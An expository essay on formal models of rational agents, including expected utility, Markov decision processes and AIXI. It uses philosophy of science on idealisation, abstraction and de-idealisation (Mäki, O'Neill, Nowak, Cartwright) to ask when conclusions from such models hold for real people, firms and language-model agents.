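# Idealised models of rational agents and how to judge whether they hold for real systems

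## What formal models of rational agents assume

A formal model of a rational agent is a mathematical description of something that makes choices. The agent has preferences over outcomes, beliefs about what its actions will bring about, and a rule for picking the action that best serves its preferences. Economists use such models for buyers, investors and firms. Philosophers use them to work out what it means to choose well, and computer scientists use them to state the problems that learning machines solve. AI safety researchers use them to try to forecast how systems more capable than today's would behave.

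Formal models of rational agents are idealised. They describe an agent in ways known to be partly untrue of any real system, because the description serves some purpose. The idealised agent never has conflicting preferences, thinks without using time or resources, and keeps the same goal throughout. No human, company or AI system is like that, so anyone who proves something about the idealised agent still needs to give a reason for believing it of a real one.

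### Expected utility

In a 1944 book, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences alone. Their agent compares lotteries, which are options that yield prizes with stated probabilities. A sure thing counts as a lottery with a single prize. The agent's comparisons must satisfy four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) formulates as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

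Given any two lotteries, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or considers them equally good. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone equally satisfied with an apple and a banana, which is consistent with completeness. A person's preferences are incomplete if they have no way of comparing, for example, justice with mercy.

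Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The usual defence is the "money pump". Someone who will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a dollar to swap C for A, ends up with A again and a dollar less.

Continuity requires that if option B ranks between A and C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is as good as B. Many people object that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

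Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins with the same bias. Heads on one coin wins the apple, heads on the other wins the banana, and tails on either wins chocolate. Independence requires the agent to prefer the apple coin whatever the bias, because the coins differ only in the fruit.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, a rule that assigns a number to each prize, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is each prize's utility times its probability, summed over the prizes: p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … An agent that chooses in this way is an expected utility maximiser. The preferences fix u except for its scale and zero point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same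 number to all of them, does not change how the agent ranks lotteries, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which days are warmer.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She assigns utility 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 5 to staying dry while carrying one, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes the umbrella.

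The 5 means that the walker likes carrying the umbrella exactly as much as an even gamble between her best and worst outcomes, because 5 is halfway between 0 and 10. Leaving the umbrella at home gives her only a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so she should carry it. Another walker who ranks the outcomes in the same order, but with utilities of 8, 4 and 2, should leave it at home. For him, 4 is only a third of the way from 2 to 8, so a 0.4 chance of the best outcome is more than he needs. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for carrying it.

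The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem lets an observer represent a consistent chooser as maximising expected utility, even if the chooser never calculates anything. Some economists are content with this because they take preferences to be just dispositions to choose. On that view completeness holds automatically, since a person who faces two options has to end up with one of them. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, which makes completeness a substantial claim about the chooser's mind. The theorem also takes probabilities as given. Leonard Savage removed that limit in 1954 with a longer list of axioms, from which he derived both the agent's probabilities and its utilities.

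### Choices over time

A Markov decision process extends the problem over many steps. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, transition probabilities, rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after a given action. The reward is a single number received at each step, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent seeks the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … "Markov" means that the current state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy gives the highest possible expected discounted reward from every state.

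The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans or wait for people to bring them, and when the battery is low it can also go home and recharge. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery dies someone has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3. The chapter leaves the other quantities as letters. Illustrative values are two cans per successful search, one per wait, and an even chance that a search takes the battery down a level (from high to low, or from low to dead).

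With γ = 0.9, recharging on a low battery has an expected discounted reward of 12.4, compared with 12.2 for waiting and 11.3 for searching. The optimal policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. With the same office and rewards but γ = 0.5, which gives later cans less weight, recharging is worth 1.7, waiting 2.0 and searching 0.8, so the robot does best to wait when its battery is low.

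Many researchers in reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents by reward, accept Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" that any goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues worked out what conditions preferences must meet for this to hold. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms yield a utility for whole histories, but the reward for a step may then depend on all earlier steps, whereas in a Markov decision process it depends on the latest step alone. To rule out this dependence, a fifth axiom requires that putting the same experience t before each of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t. The utility of t followed by history h is then r(t) + γ(t)u(h), and applying this formula repeatedly gives a discounted sum of rewards. Preferences that fit a Markov reward are therefore a special case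 of those that fit expected utility.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an agent that has to learn what kind of environment it is in. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* assumes only that the environment follows a computable probability distribution, one that some computer program could generate. AIXI treats every such environment as a hypothesis, initially gives simpler ones exponentially more weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward over the weighted mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no other agent gets more reward on average over that mixture, though another may do better in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can even produce a series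 of provisional answers that always settles on AIXI's choice, partly because of the difficulty of telling whether two actions tie exactly. Such a program does exist for a version of AIXI that accepts actions slightly short of optimal. Because AIXI is uncomputable, its hypotheses also cannot include AIXI itself, so it cannot represent itself as part of the world.

### Five shared assumptions

These models differ in how much their agents know and how far ahead they look. Their standard forms share five assumptions. Some of these assumptions omit features of real choosers, and others add features that real choosers lack.

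Formal models assume that an agent has *complete and stable preferences*, meaning that it can rank all options and the ranking does not change. A person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. A board of directors that votes by majority can prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A even though each director's preferences are consistent. A language-model agent (a language model running in software that lets it act through tools) may change its choice when someone rewords the question. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, cite several studies in which language models appear irrational, but caution that the researchers judged the models by measures other than those that training had optimised.

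Formal models of rational agents assume that an agent has one fixed goal, defined by a single utility function or reward that it cannot rewrite. Amartya Sen proposed that a person needs at least three preference rankings, one for narrow self-interest, one that includes sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may conflict with both. Firms change their aims when they change owners, and a language-model agent takes on a new task with each user.

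*Logical omniscience and unlimited computation.* A logically omniscient agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. On learning the rules of chess, it would know at once whether White can force a win, because the answer follows from the rules. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes this assumption by requiring the agent to treat a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall probability of each final prize, however many layers there are. In a Markov decision process, the optimal policy is the one that scores highest, regardless of how much computation is needed to find it, and AIXI weighs every computable environment with no limit on computation. Real agents can do only a limited amount of computation. A person can know how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people,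 short of time and computing power, "satisfice", which means they take the first option that meets some level of aspiration. A firm stops its market research when the budget runs out, and a language-model agent can process only a limited amount of text before it must act.

*A sharp boundary between agent and world.* Formal models assume that the agent and the world interact only through the agent's actions and the observations and rewards it receives. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the boundary at the limit of the agent's control, so a robot's motors usually count as part of the environment, and engineers draw the boundary in different places for different tasks. Real agents are embedded, meaning that they are part of the environment they reason about and can be changed by it. Someone who stays up all night alters the brain that will make decisions in the morning. A firm's staff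 may also be its customers and shareholders. A language-model agent may be able to edit files on the machine that runs it, including its own instructions.

Formal models assume *a single decision-maker*, with one set of preferences governing every choice. But people set an alarm at night and switch it off at seven, and a firm's sales department promises things that its lawyers then forbid. Developers often build a language-model agent from several calls to a model, one to plan and others to carry out parts of the plan, each given only part of the record.

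### What a model is valid for

Philosophers of science call the part of the world that a model represents its target system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists omniscient and fully rational agents, along with frictionless planes and point masses, as familiar idealisations. Every model differs from its target, so nobody rejects one merely for that. Engineers learn about the drag on a ship from a model one hundredth of its size, but they first have to work out how the model's drag relates to the ship's, because they cannot simply multiply it by a hundred.

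A model is valid for a stated use when a conclusion drawn in it holds of the target. Different uses depend on different parts of a model. The can-collecting robot's real battery, for example, has a continuous charge, while the model's has two levels. An engineer can still use the model to explain why the robot heads home when its battery is low, provided that something in the controller does respond to the value of later cans. She could not use it to predict the minute at which the robot will turn round. To evaluate the robot, she can compare its haul with that of the optimal policy and attribute any shortfall to the robot. If she is designing the controller, a policy that she computes in the model has to work in the office.

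Expected utility theory has had a similar range of uses. Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces philosophers' interest in it to two separate questions, how one ought to act and what actions reveal about the actor's mind. Economists have used it to describe people's choices and also to predict them without any claim about the underlying psychology. The theory can suit one of these uses and fail at another, as in a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many take the chance at the larger prize.

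No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is zero, the preference for certain money implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the other choice implies the reverse. The theory therefore fails to predict what these people do. It may still be the right standard for what they should do, because people can break a rule without refuting it. Some decision theorists instead conclude that independence is too strict a rule, because the choices seem sensible on reflection.

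Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal of a perfect agent can guide practical research only if a real computer can approach it, so they looked for a version of AIXI that meets this condition. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence. This bound holds even though nobody can build AIXI, because the maximum average reward over all computable environments limits every machine. But it doesn't determine how close any actual machine will come to the bound, or how the machine will behave as it approaches it.

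## Isolating a quality and adding or removing qualities

The model of the can-collecting robot omits the robot's colour and gives its battery exactly two charge levels. Both choices make the model differ from the real robot, but only the second can lead an engineer into error, because it introduces a false assumption. Any conclusion she derives from that assumption may also be false.

An *isolational construct* is a model that keeps one quality of a real system and leaves the rest unmentioned, so every statement in it is true of that system. An *associational construct* describes an object that has qualities the real system lacks, or lacks qualities the real system has, so at least one statement in it is false of that system. Suppose a modeller writes that Ana prefers tea to coffee, which leaves open whether she can rank every other pair of drinks. Adding that she can would probably be false,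 and would then make the construct associational. Writing that Ana never gets thirsty would also make it associational, by removing a quality she has. Neither label is standard in the philosophy of science, which has several older pairs of terms for similar contrasts.

The statements in an isolational construct are true of its target, so whatever validly follows from them is also true of the target. But little follows from them. For example, Ana's preference for tea over coffee does not determine what she will order in a shop that sells forty drinks. A complete ranking of drinks determines a choice from every menu, but then someone has to show that Ana would make those choices. A true statement about one quality may also be a poor guide to a system in which many qualities act at once.

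The two kinds of model also have to be de-idealised differently. *How Narratives Can Deidealize Models* observes that philosophers often picture de-idealisation as adding back causes that a model left out, while Peruzzi and Cevolani explicitly define it as replacing an assumption with a more realistic one. Adding is enough for an isolational construct, because another true premise doesn't undo any conclusion that already follows from the others. In an associational construct, the modeller has to replace an assumption, and earlier conclusions may no longer hold. For example, an engineer who gives the robot a continuous battery has to work out the optimal policy again and may get a different one.

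### Older versions of the distinction

Philosophers of science usually call leaving something out "abstraction" and distorting it "idealisation". This sense of "idealisation" is narrower than the one that covers any description known to be untrue. In *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, Stuart and Kozlov (2024) report that this is still the dominant way to draw the distinction in their field. They cite Peter Godfrey-Smith, who says that an abstract description leaves out a lot, while an idealised one describes an imaginary system that would be a concrete thing if it existed.

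Onora O'Neill drew much the same line in moral philosophy in 1987, in answer to critics who found theories of justice too abstract. She held that abstraction leaves out some of the predicates (anything that can be ascribed to a thing) that are true of people, whereas idealisation ascribes predicates that are false of them. *Justice, gender and international boundaries* (O'Neill 1993) argues that nobody can avoid abstraction, but that people can avoid relying on fictitious premises, which is the real fault. She criticises idealised conceptions of autonomy and independence, among others, and her test case is poor women in vulnerable economies. Suppose a theory counts a bargain as fair whenever independent parties accept it. A woman whose family lives on what a single buyer pays her may accept a low price because she cannot refuse. If the theory assumes that she is independent, it will count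 her bargain as fair. A theory that only omitted her circumstances could not be used to judge the bargain until someone supplied them.

O'Neill objects that in idealised accounts of agents, "much (too much) that is false of human agents is added" (quoted in Mäki 2020, *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*). Other critics object to what is missing. *The economic agent* reports John Davis's argument that economics needs fundamental reform because its agents lack some essential properties of human individuals. An associational construct can go wrong by adding false qualities or by lacking essential ones. Davis's argument has less force against a model that merely omits a property, though, because a description that doesn't mention sympathy need not describe a person who has none.

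Uskali Mäki, a philosopher of economics, treats omission and idealisation as two ways to isolate a single factor for study. A modeller can omit the other factors by not mentioning them, or idealise them by giving them an extreme value, such as zero or infinity, that the modeller knows to be false. Mäki compares this to laboratory control. An experimenter pumps the air out of a tube to see what gravity does alone, and a theorist gets the same effect by assuming that air pressure is zero.

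Mäki's main example is Johann Heinrich von Thünen's "isolated state", published in 1826. Von Thünen imagined a flat plain with uniform soil and climate, a single town at its centre, no contact with the outside world, and perfectly informed farmers who maximise their gains. Land is more expensive near the town, but transport costs rise with distance. Each farmer balances the two, and the crops end up in concentric rings around the town. Hardly any of these assumptions is true of a real region, so the model is associational, yet von Thünen built it to isolate the effect of distance. Mäki uses "isolation" for what the modeller is trying to do and "isolational" for what the finished model contains.

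Mäki also rejects the idea, which he finds in O'Neill, that an idealisation is a false assertion about the world. An economist who sets a country's exports and imports to zero does not believe that the country has no trade. She may mean that trade is too small to matter for her purpose (a negligibility claim), or that the model is for countries where trade is negligible (an applicability claim). She may also mean only that the assumption makes the mathematics manageable, or that a later version of the model will drop it. Each of these claims could be true. They do not turn an associational construct into an isolational one, but a critic can check them, for example by measuring how much the trade matters or by looking for the later model.

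Menno Rol, whom Korth cites in a thesis on idealised models in economics, also treats abstraction and the distortion of properties as separate operations. Two gas laws show why the distinction is useful. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, T temperature and R a constant, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. The van der Waals law is (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, where a stands for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they take up. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a one-litre flask, the ideal law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres and the van der Waals law about 22.1. In a 25-litre flask the two differ by less than half a per cent, so anyone using the ideal law there has good grounds for a negligibility claim.

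Setting the constants a and b to zero turns the van der Waals law into the ideal gas law. This is an idealisation, because no gas has those values. Writing a and b as letters rather than numbers is an abstraction, because it leaves open which gas the law describes. Abstraction can make a description more general without making it less true. The van der Waals law with its letters is therefore as abstract as the ideal gas law but less idealised, although it is still an approximation.

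Max Weber's "ideal type" combines both operations. According to Mäki, Weber first abstracts the features that a number of cases share and then accentuates them until no real case fits. Weber's examples include bureaucracy, capitalism and the economic man who acts only on rational calculation. He did not expect to find instances of these types, and called the ideal type a "purely ideal limiting concept" with which real situations are compared. If an investor sells in a panic, a Weberian works out what a calm and well-informed investor would have done and then looks for the causes of the difference. The explanation comes from what the ideal type excludes, such as fear and error. The conclusion is about the gap between model and target, so it can be sound even though the model is false, provided that the modeller has worked out correctly what the calm investor would do.

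### Sorting the five assumptions

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes complete and stable preferences. This assumption is associational for anyone with gaps in their ranking, such as a person who cannot compare justice with mercy, because it adds comparisons they do not make. A list of only the comparisons they do make would be isolational, but the theorem would no longer yield a single utility function.

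Whether the assumption of *one fixed goal* is associational depends on how long a period the model covers. To explain a single choice, a modeller needs to know only what the agent wants at that moment, not whether its goal will change later. A Markov decision process applies the same reward function at every step, which rules out a change of aim and makes the assumption associational for a firm that may get new owners. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) identifies a further requirement that applies even to a single choice. Formalising behaviour in this way assumes that the agent can specify a quantity such that maximising it amounts to behaving rationally, which many people could not do.

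The *sharp boundary* between agent and world is associational for any embedded agent, because the model adds a separation that the real agent lacks. In a Markov decision process for a robot that collects cans in an office, the robot may drain its battery or lose cans, but nothing that happens in the office can rewrite its policy. This inaccuracy is negligible for a walker with an umbrella, since rain will not change how she makes decisions, but we can't assume it is negligible for a language-model agent with access to its own instructions.

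The assumption of *a single decision-maker* can be isolational. An economist who treats a firm as one buyer leaves out its departments, but everything in her model is true if the firm's purchases fit one consistent ranking. The same model is associational when applied to a board that votes for A over B, B over C, and C over A, because it ascribes to the board a consistent ranking that the board does not have. Whether a model is isolational or associational therefore depends on its target as well as its content.

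Researchers in agent foundations, the conceptual and formal study of what agents are, disagree about how far their models depart from the world. In the online discussion *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, one commenter says the field studies a strange alternate world in which agents know their own source code and perfect predictors exist. The commenter calls this world "not an abstraction of our world", although many aspects of real decision-making have counterparts there. Another replies that mechanics courses begin with frictionless surfaces, and that the idealisation reflects the poor state of the mathematics so far, which implies that later models will drop the false assumptions. A third points out that some work in the field already does without them.

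### The case of unlimited computation

The expected utility formula has no term for the effort of calculating expected utility. A modeller may mean that this effort is outside the model, which is isolational, or that the calculation takes no effort, which is associational. The formula is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from it which one the modeller means.

Isolating a quality and adding or removing qualities can support different conclusions. Suppose a walker calculates that taking her umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4. Once she has done the calculation, she prefers to take the umbrella, however much time and trouble the calculation took. The advice that she should always calculate, however, holds only if calculating takes little or no time and trouble. If she would otherwise have left the umbrella at home, calculating gains her 1, and she is better off not calculating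 if the time and trouble outweigh that gain.

Some models, such as AIXI, cannot be given the isolational reading because they explicitly assume unlimited computation. Other models include a limit in their definition. *Ideal agent*, a wiki article on AI safety, notes that an agent can be ideal in only some respects, and gives the example of the ideal polynomial-time agent. This would be the best agent among those whose number of computing steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which is a generous but explicit limit.

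### A test for conclusions

To test whether a conclusion depends on an idealisation, a modeller can take a quantity that the model treats as zero or perfect, leave it unspecified, and derive the conclusion again. Suppose a model sets a quantity c to zero and yields a conclusion Q. The modeller then lets c take any value it might have in a real system. If Q still follows, the derivation never needed c to be zero, and Q is as secure as if the model had left c out. Otherwise, the argument for Q relied on the false value. Some of a model's conclusions can pass this test while others fail.

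The standard model behind the claim that a larger reward for choosing A makes an agent more likely to choose A assumes that the agent compares A with its alternatives perfectly and at no cost. We can leave the cost unspecified by letting σ stand for a procedure for deciding, such as guessing, making a list or thinking for an hour. Each procedure leads to A with probability P(σ). Its value apart from the reward for A, after subtracting the cost of the thinking, is V(σ). If the reward for choosing A has utility r, the agent does best with the procedure that maximises V(σ) + rP(σ).

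Suppose the reward rises from r to r′ and the best procedure changes from σ to σ′. Since σ was best before, V(σ) + rP(σ) ≥ V(σ′) + rP(σ′). Since σ′ is best now, V(σ′) + r′P(σ′) ≥ V(σ) + r′P(σ). Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives (r′ − r)(P(σ′) − P(σ)) ≥ 0. Since the reward rose, the probability of choosing A cannot have fallen, whatever the cost of thinking. It may stay the same, for instance if the agent was already certain to choose A.

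This argument still assumes that the agent finds the best procedure. But the claim also holds for a chooser that makes mistakes, as long as it chooses an option more often the more it values it. Suppose that A and B are equally good and someone adds a reward worth 1 to A. A perfect maximiser now always chooses A. A chooser that follows the logistic curve, a common model of noisy choice, goes from choosing A 50% of the time to 73%, and one with five times as much noise goes from 50% to 55%. All three shift towards A, but by very different amounts, so predicting how much behaviour will change requires knowing how noisy the agent is.

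The claim holds only if the reward reveals nothing about A, since a person offered $500 instead of $5 to taste a drink may wonder what is in it. The agent must also want the reward. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives the example of two agents who both care about the number of bicycles in the world, but one wants as many as possible and the other as few as possible. Offering bicycles for choosing A would attract one and repel the other. The paper also points out that if a modeller allows any utility function, even a constant one qualifies, under which every outcome is equally good. Describing something as an agent with a constant utility function produces no false predictions, but no informative ones either, so a modeller who leaves too much unspecified may be unable to derive anything.

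The result is different for the claim that an agent never pays to have a theorem checked. Suppose a firm wants to sell an encryption system whose security rests on a theorem. Selling it has a utility of 100 if the theorem is true and −1,000 if it is false, and not selling has a utility of 0. A mathematician who always gets the right answer offers to check the proof for a fee. A logically omniscient firm already knows whether the theorem follows from the axioms it accepts, so her report could not change its decision and it would pay nothing for it.

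Without perfect knowledge, the firm assigns some probability p to the theorem being true. If p is 0.95, selling without a check has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. With a check, the firm sells only if the theorem is true, which is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95 before the fee, so the check is worth paying for at any fee below 50. In general, the check is worth the smaller of 100p and 1,000(1 − p), which is zero only if the firm is certain that the theorem is true or certain that it is false.

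The conclusion therefore fails for real reasoners, because every one of them is unsure of some theorem that matters to it. It does hold in easy cases, such as 12 × 12, which nobody would pay to have checked because a mistake is too unlikely to justify any fee. The chance of a mistake in a two-hundred-page proof is not negligible, and a modeller who assumed logical omniscience would wrongly predict that the firm turns the mathematician away.

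*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses similar reasoning to discuss how to measure the value of an explanation. An explanation that conveys nothing directly about the state of the world can't help a fully rational agent, but it can help an agent for which thinking takes time or effort. Such an agent may act on less information than the signal in front of it contains, or it may have accurate beliefs and still fail to choose the best action. The mathematician's report is this kind of explanation because it contains only what already followed from the axioms.

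*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) shows that isolating real reasoners from outside influence may not be enough to make them match the ideal. In its thought experiment, agents are commanded to state what they know, then cut off from all their senses so that nothing outside can change their knowledge. An agent might still assert A, and assert that A implies B, but never assert B, perhaps because its memory is limited. The paper excludes such agents on the grounds that there is little to say about them.

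### Whether isolating a quality always distorts it

Some philosophers doubt that a model can leave anything out without distorting what remains. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1836 that political economy "makes entire abstraction of every other human passion or motive" apart from the desire for wealth and two motives that constantly oppose it, the dislike of work and the wish for immediate enjoyment. Mäki reads Mill's theory as implicitly giving the excluded motives a strength of zero rather than simply omitting them, and it is hard to see how else the theory could be used to predict what people will do. A person in the model behaves exactly as someone with no other motives would. Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, also rejects the common account of abstraction as the omission of irrelevant features, using an example from oceanography.

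The usual reply accepts that the model distorts, but holds that this matters only if the conclusion depends on the distortion. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* calls this the standard view and quotes Michael Strevens, who holds that idealised models distort only details that do not matter to what they explain. *Uncommon Features*, an essay in political philosophy, similarly distinguishes a model from the "model-to-world inferences" that people draw from it. Charles Mills had charged that ideal theories of justice are complicit in oppression. The essay answers that idealisation can also serve opponents of injustice, depending on the inferences they draw. In the claim about rewards, for example, the standard model misdescribes the cost of thinking, but this does no harm because the conclusion is the same at every cost.

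Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, challenges this reply. The reply assumes that one can divide a model into accurate and inaccurate parts and credit the accurate parts with the result. Rice argues that this requires three assumptions that scientific models do not typically satisfy. The theorem example gives him some support. If the firm is not logically omniscient but can compute for free, it will check the proof itself and pay nobody. If computing is expensive but the firm is logically omniscient, it already knows the answer and again pays nobody. A modeller who relaxed one assumption at a time would find that the firm still pays nobody, and might decide that both idealisations are harmless. The conclusion fails only when she relaxes them together. Showing that a conclusion survives without one assumption therefore proves little while a related assumption is still in place.

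The figure of 0.95 raises a harder problem. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so a firm that is 95% sure of a proposition that follows from its axioms already violates the theory. The calculation of the check's value therefore uses the expected utility formula while dropping logical omniscience, which the formula's usual justification assumes. Correcting the idealised model of a gas is easy, because the van der Waals law includes the missing quantities. *Explanatory idealizations* (2010) reports that Robert Batterman calls an idealisation "controllable" when theory shows how to compensate for it. Logical omniscience is much less controllable, since a modeller who drops it also needs new rules for assigning probabilities to theorems the reasoner has not yet proved. The rough calculation is still enough to refute the word "never", because it needs only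 a reasoner that is unsure and has something to lose, but it is a weaker basis for saying exactly how much the firm should pay.

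## The view that a model is valid when it isolates a real tendency

According to the oldest defence of idealised models, they are false, but a well-chosen one can still show what one real factor does. Galileo worked out how a body would fall without resistance, although every body he dropped fell through air. Gravity pulls on a body whether or not air is in the way, so anyone who can work out what the air does can still use his law as a guide to real falls. On this view, a conclusion drawn in a model holds for the target system if the system really has the tendency that the model isolates and the modeller can add the missing factors back in.

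### A falling body with and without drag

Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, works through an example from the philosopher of physics John Norton. A body of unit mass falls from rest. Gravity accelerates it at g, and the air slows it in proportion to its speed v, so dv/dt = g − μv, where μ measures the drag. The solution is v = (g/μ)(1 − e^(−μt)), or, as a series, v = gt − gμt²/2 + gμ²t³/6 − … If μ is zero, only the first term remains, which gives Galileo's law that speed grows in proportion to time, v = gt.

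Suppose that g is 9.8 metres per second squared and μ is 0.1 per second. After one second, Galileo's law gives a speed of 9.8 metres per second and the full equation gives 9.3. After ten seconds, the figures are 98 and 62. Adding the first correction for drag, −gμt²/2, to Galileo's law gives 9.3 after one second and 49 after ten, which is too low but closer than 98. After twenty seconds, the corrected law gives a speed of zero, while the full equation gives 85. A modeller who adds back part of what is missing therefore still has to find out how far the partial correction can be trusted.

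Some conclusions fail as soon as there is any drag. In a vacuum, the body gains speed without limit as it falls. In air, its speed never exceeds g/μ, which is 98 metres per second here, and a smaller μ raises this limit but does not remove it. But the same g appears in both equations, so gravity contributes as much to the acceleration in air as in a vacuum. This is why a physicist can apply a result from the vacuum to the open air.

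### Adding back what the model left out

Ernan McMullin, a philosopher of science, named the method after Galileo in *Galilean Idealization* (1985). Bakshi quotes his distinction between two forms of it. In causal idealisation, a scientist simplifies the situation, in a laboratory or in thought, to study one cause at a time. In construct idealisation, she simplifies the description and leaves the situation as it is. In both, she can restore the complications later, and McMullin thought that succeeding at this was evidence that the simple model had got something right.

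One of McMullin's examples is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) describes in detail. Bohr treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy and ignored relativity, although the electron moves at a noticeable fraction of the speed of light. His model still gave the correct value, to three figures, of the Rydberg constant, which determines the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity, and the improved theory predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, a splitting of its lines that Bohr's version had not covered. McMullin argued that a model would not be so fertile unless it fitted the real structure of the atom fairly well.

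Bakshi calls a version of this argument "a cheap way out", and the later history of the Bohr model gives some reason to doubt the argument. Physicists kept refining the model, but discrepancies with experiment persisted, and they gave it up before Schrödinger's theory replaced it. Electrons turned out not to travel in orbits. A run of successful corrections is therefore good evidence that a model has isolated something real, but it doesn't show which part of the model corresponds to it.

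Leszek Nowak, a Polish philosopher, gave the method a logical form in the 1970s and called the return journey "concretisation". Hanzel (2015), in *Idealizations, Ceteris Paribus Clauses, Idealizational Laws, and All That*, writes out the scheme. An idealised law with k false conditions has the form:

If x is a G, and p₁(x) = 0, and p₂(x) = 0, and … and pₖ(x) = 0, then F(x) = fₖ(H₁(x), …, Hᵣ(x)).

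G is the kind of thing that the law is about, F is the quantity to explain, the Hs are the main factors behind it, and the ps are secondary factors that the law sets to zero. In the first step towards realism, a scientist drops the condition p₁(x) = 0 and replaces fₖ with a new function, fₖ₋₁, which also depends on p₁. After k steps no false condition is left. In the example of the falling body, G is a body falling from rest, F is its speed and the main factors are gravity and time. The only condition is μ = 0, and dropping it turns gt into gt − gμt²/2 + gμ²t³/6 − … Another condition might be that gravity is equally strong at every height, and dropping that would require changing g itself.

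According to *Deidealization* (Knuuttila and Morgan, 2019), Nowak thought that scientists would usually make only a few corrections, drop the remaining conditions all at once, and claim only that the joint effect of the neglected factors stays below some threshold.

Niiniluoto (2018), in *Explanation by Idealized Theories*, corrects a logical flaw in Nowak's version. Nowak read his laws as ordinary conditionals, and in standard logic a conditional with a false "if" clause is true whatever comes after "then". No real body falls without resistance, so "if a body meets no resistance, it falls upwards" would count as true of every real body. Niiniluoto instead reads the laws as claims about what would happen if the condition held and everything else stayed as it is. The law without drag can then be true, and it follows from the full law by setting μ to zero.

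A more realistic law cannot be derived from the idealised one. The law v = gt does not imply that drag is proportional to speed, so someone has to discover this separately. Hanzel therefore holds that every step of concretisation needs some invention. The list of idealising conditions may also be incomplete. Niiniluoto notes that Newton's mechanics turned out to contain the hidden assumption that 1/c = 0, where c is the speed of light, and no one in Newton's day could have listed it as something to correct.

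The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright gives a reason to expect that what we learn from an idealised model also applies to real systems. On her account, a factor such as gravity has a *capacity*, a stable power to make its own contribution, which it exercises both in an evacuated tube and outdoors in a wind. A law describes that contribution, while what actually happens depends on everything else present. In her Oxford lecture *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?*, Cartwright (2025) recommends that economists restate their exact results as "tendency principles", which describe what a factor tends to contribute without specifying what will happen.

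Cartwright thinks that exact results hold only in what she calls small worlds. A setting is a small world for some phenomenon, relative to a body of knowledge, if that knowledge covers every factor that affects the phenomenon and includes a way to calculate their joint effect. A steel ball in a vacuum tube is a small world for physics, but an avalanche is not. Cartwright repeats the economist Trygve Haavelmo's remark that nobody asks physicists to predict the course of an avalanche, though people expect economists to predict the course of the economy. In a large world, a tendency principle is still useful, but only when combined with knowledge from other sources.

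### Ideal agents and frictionless planes

In the 2023 online discussion about the future of agent foundations, the contributor who compared ideal agents to frictionless surfaces was defending them in this way. More sophisticated forms of mechanics do apply to the real world. The contributor also warned against getting lost in the beauty of ideal worlds and forgetting the real one. The comparison supports the field's models to the extent that someone can later add back what they leave out, as mechanics does with friction.

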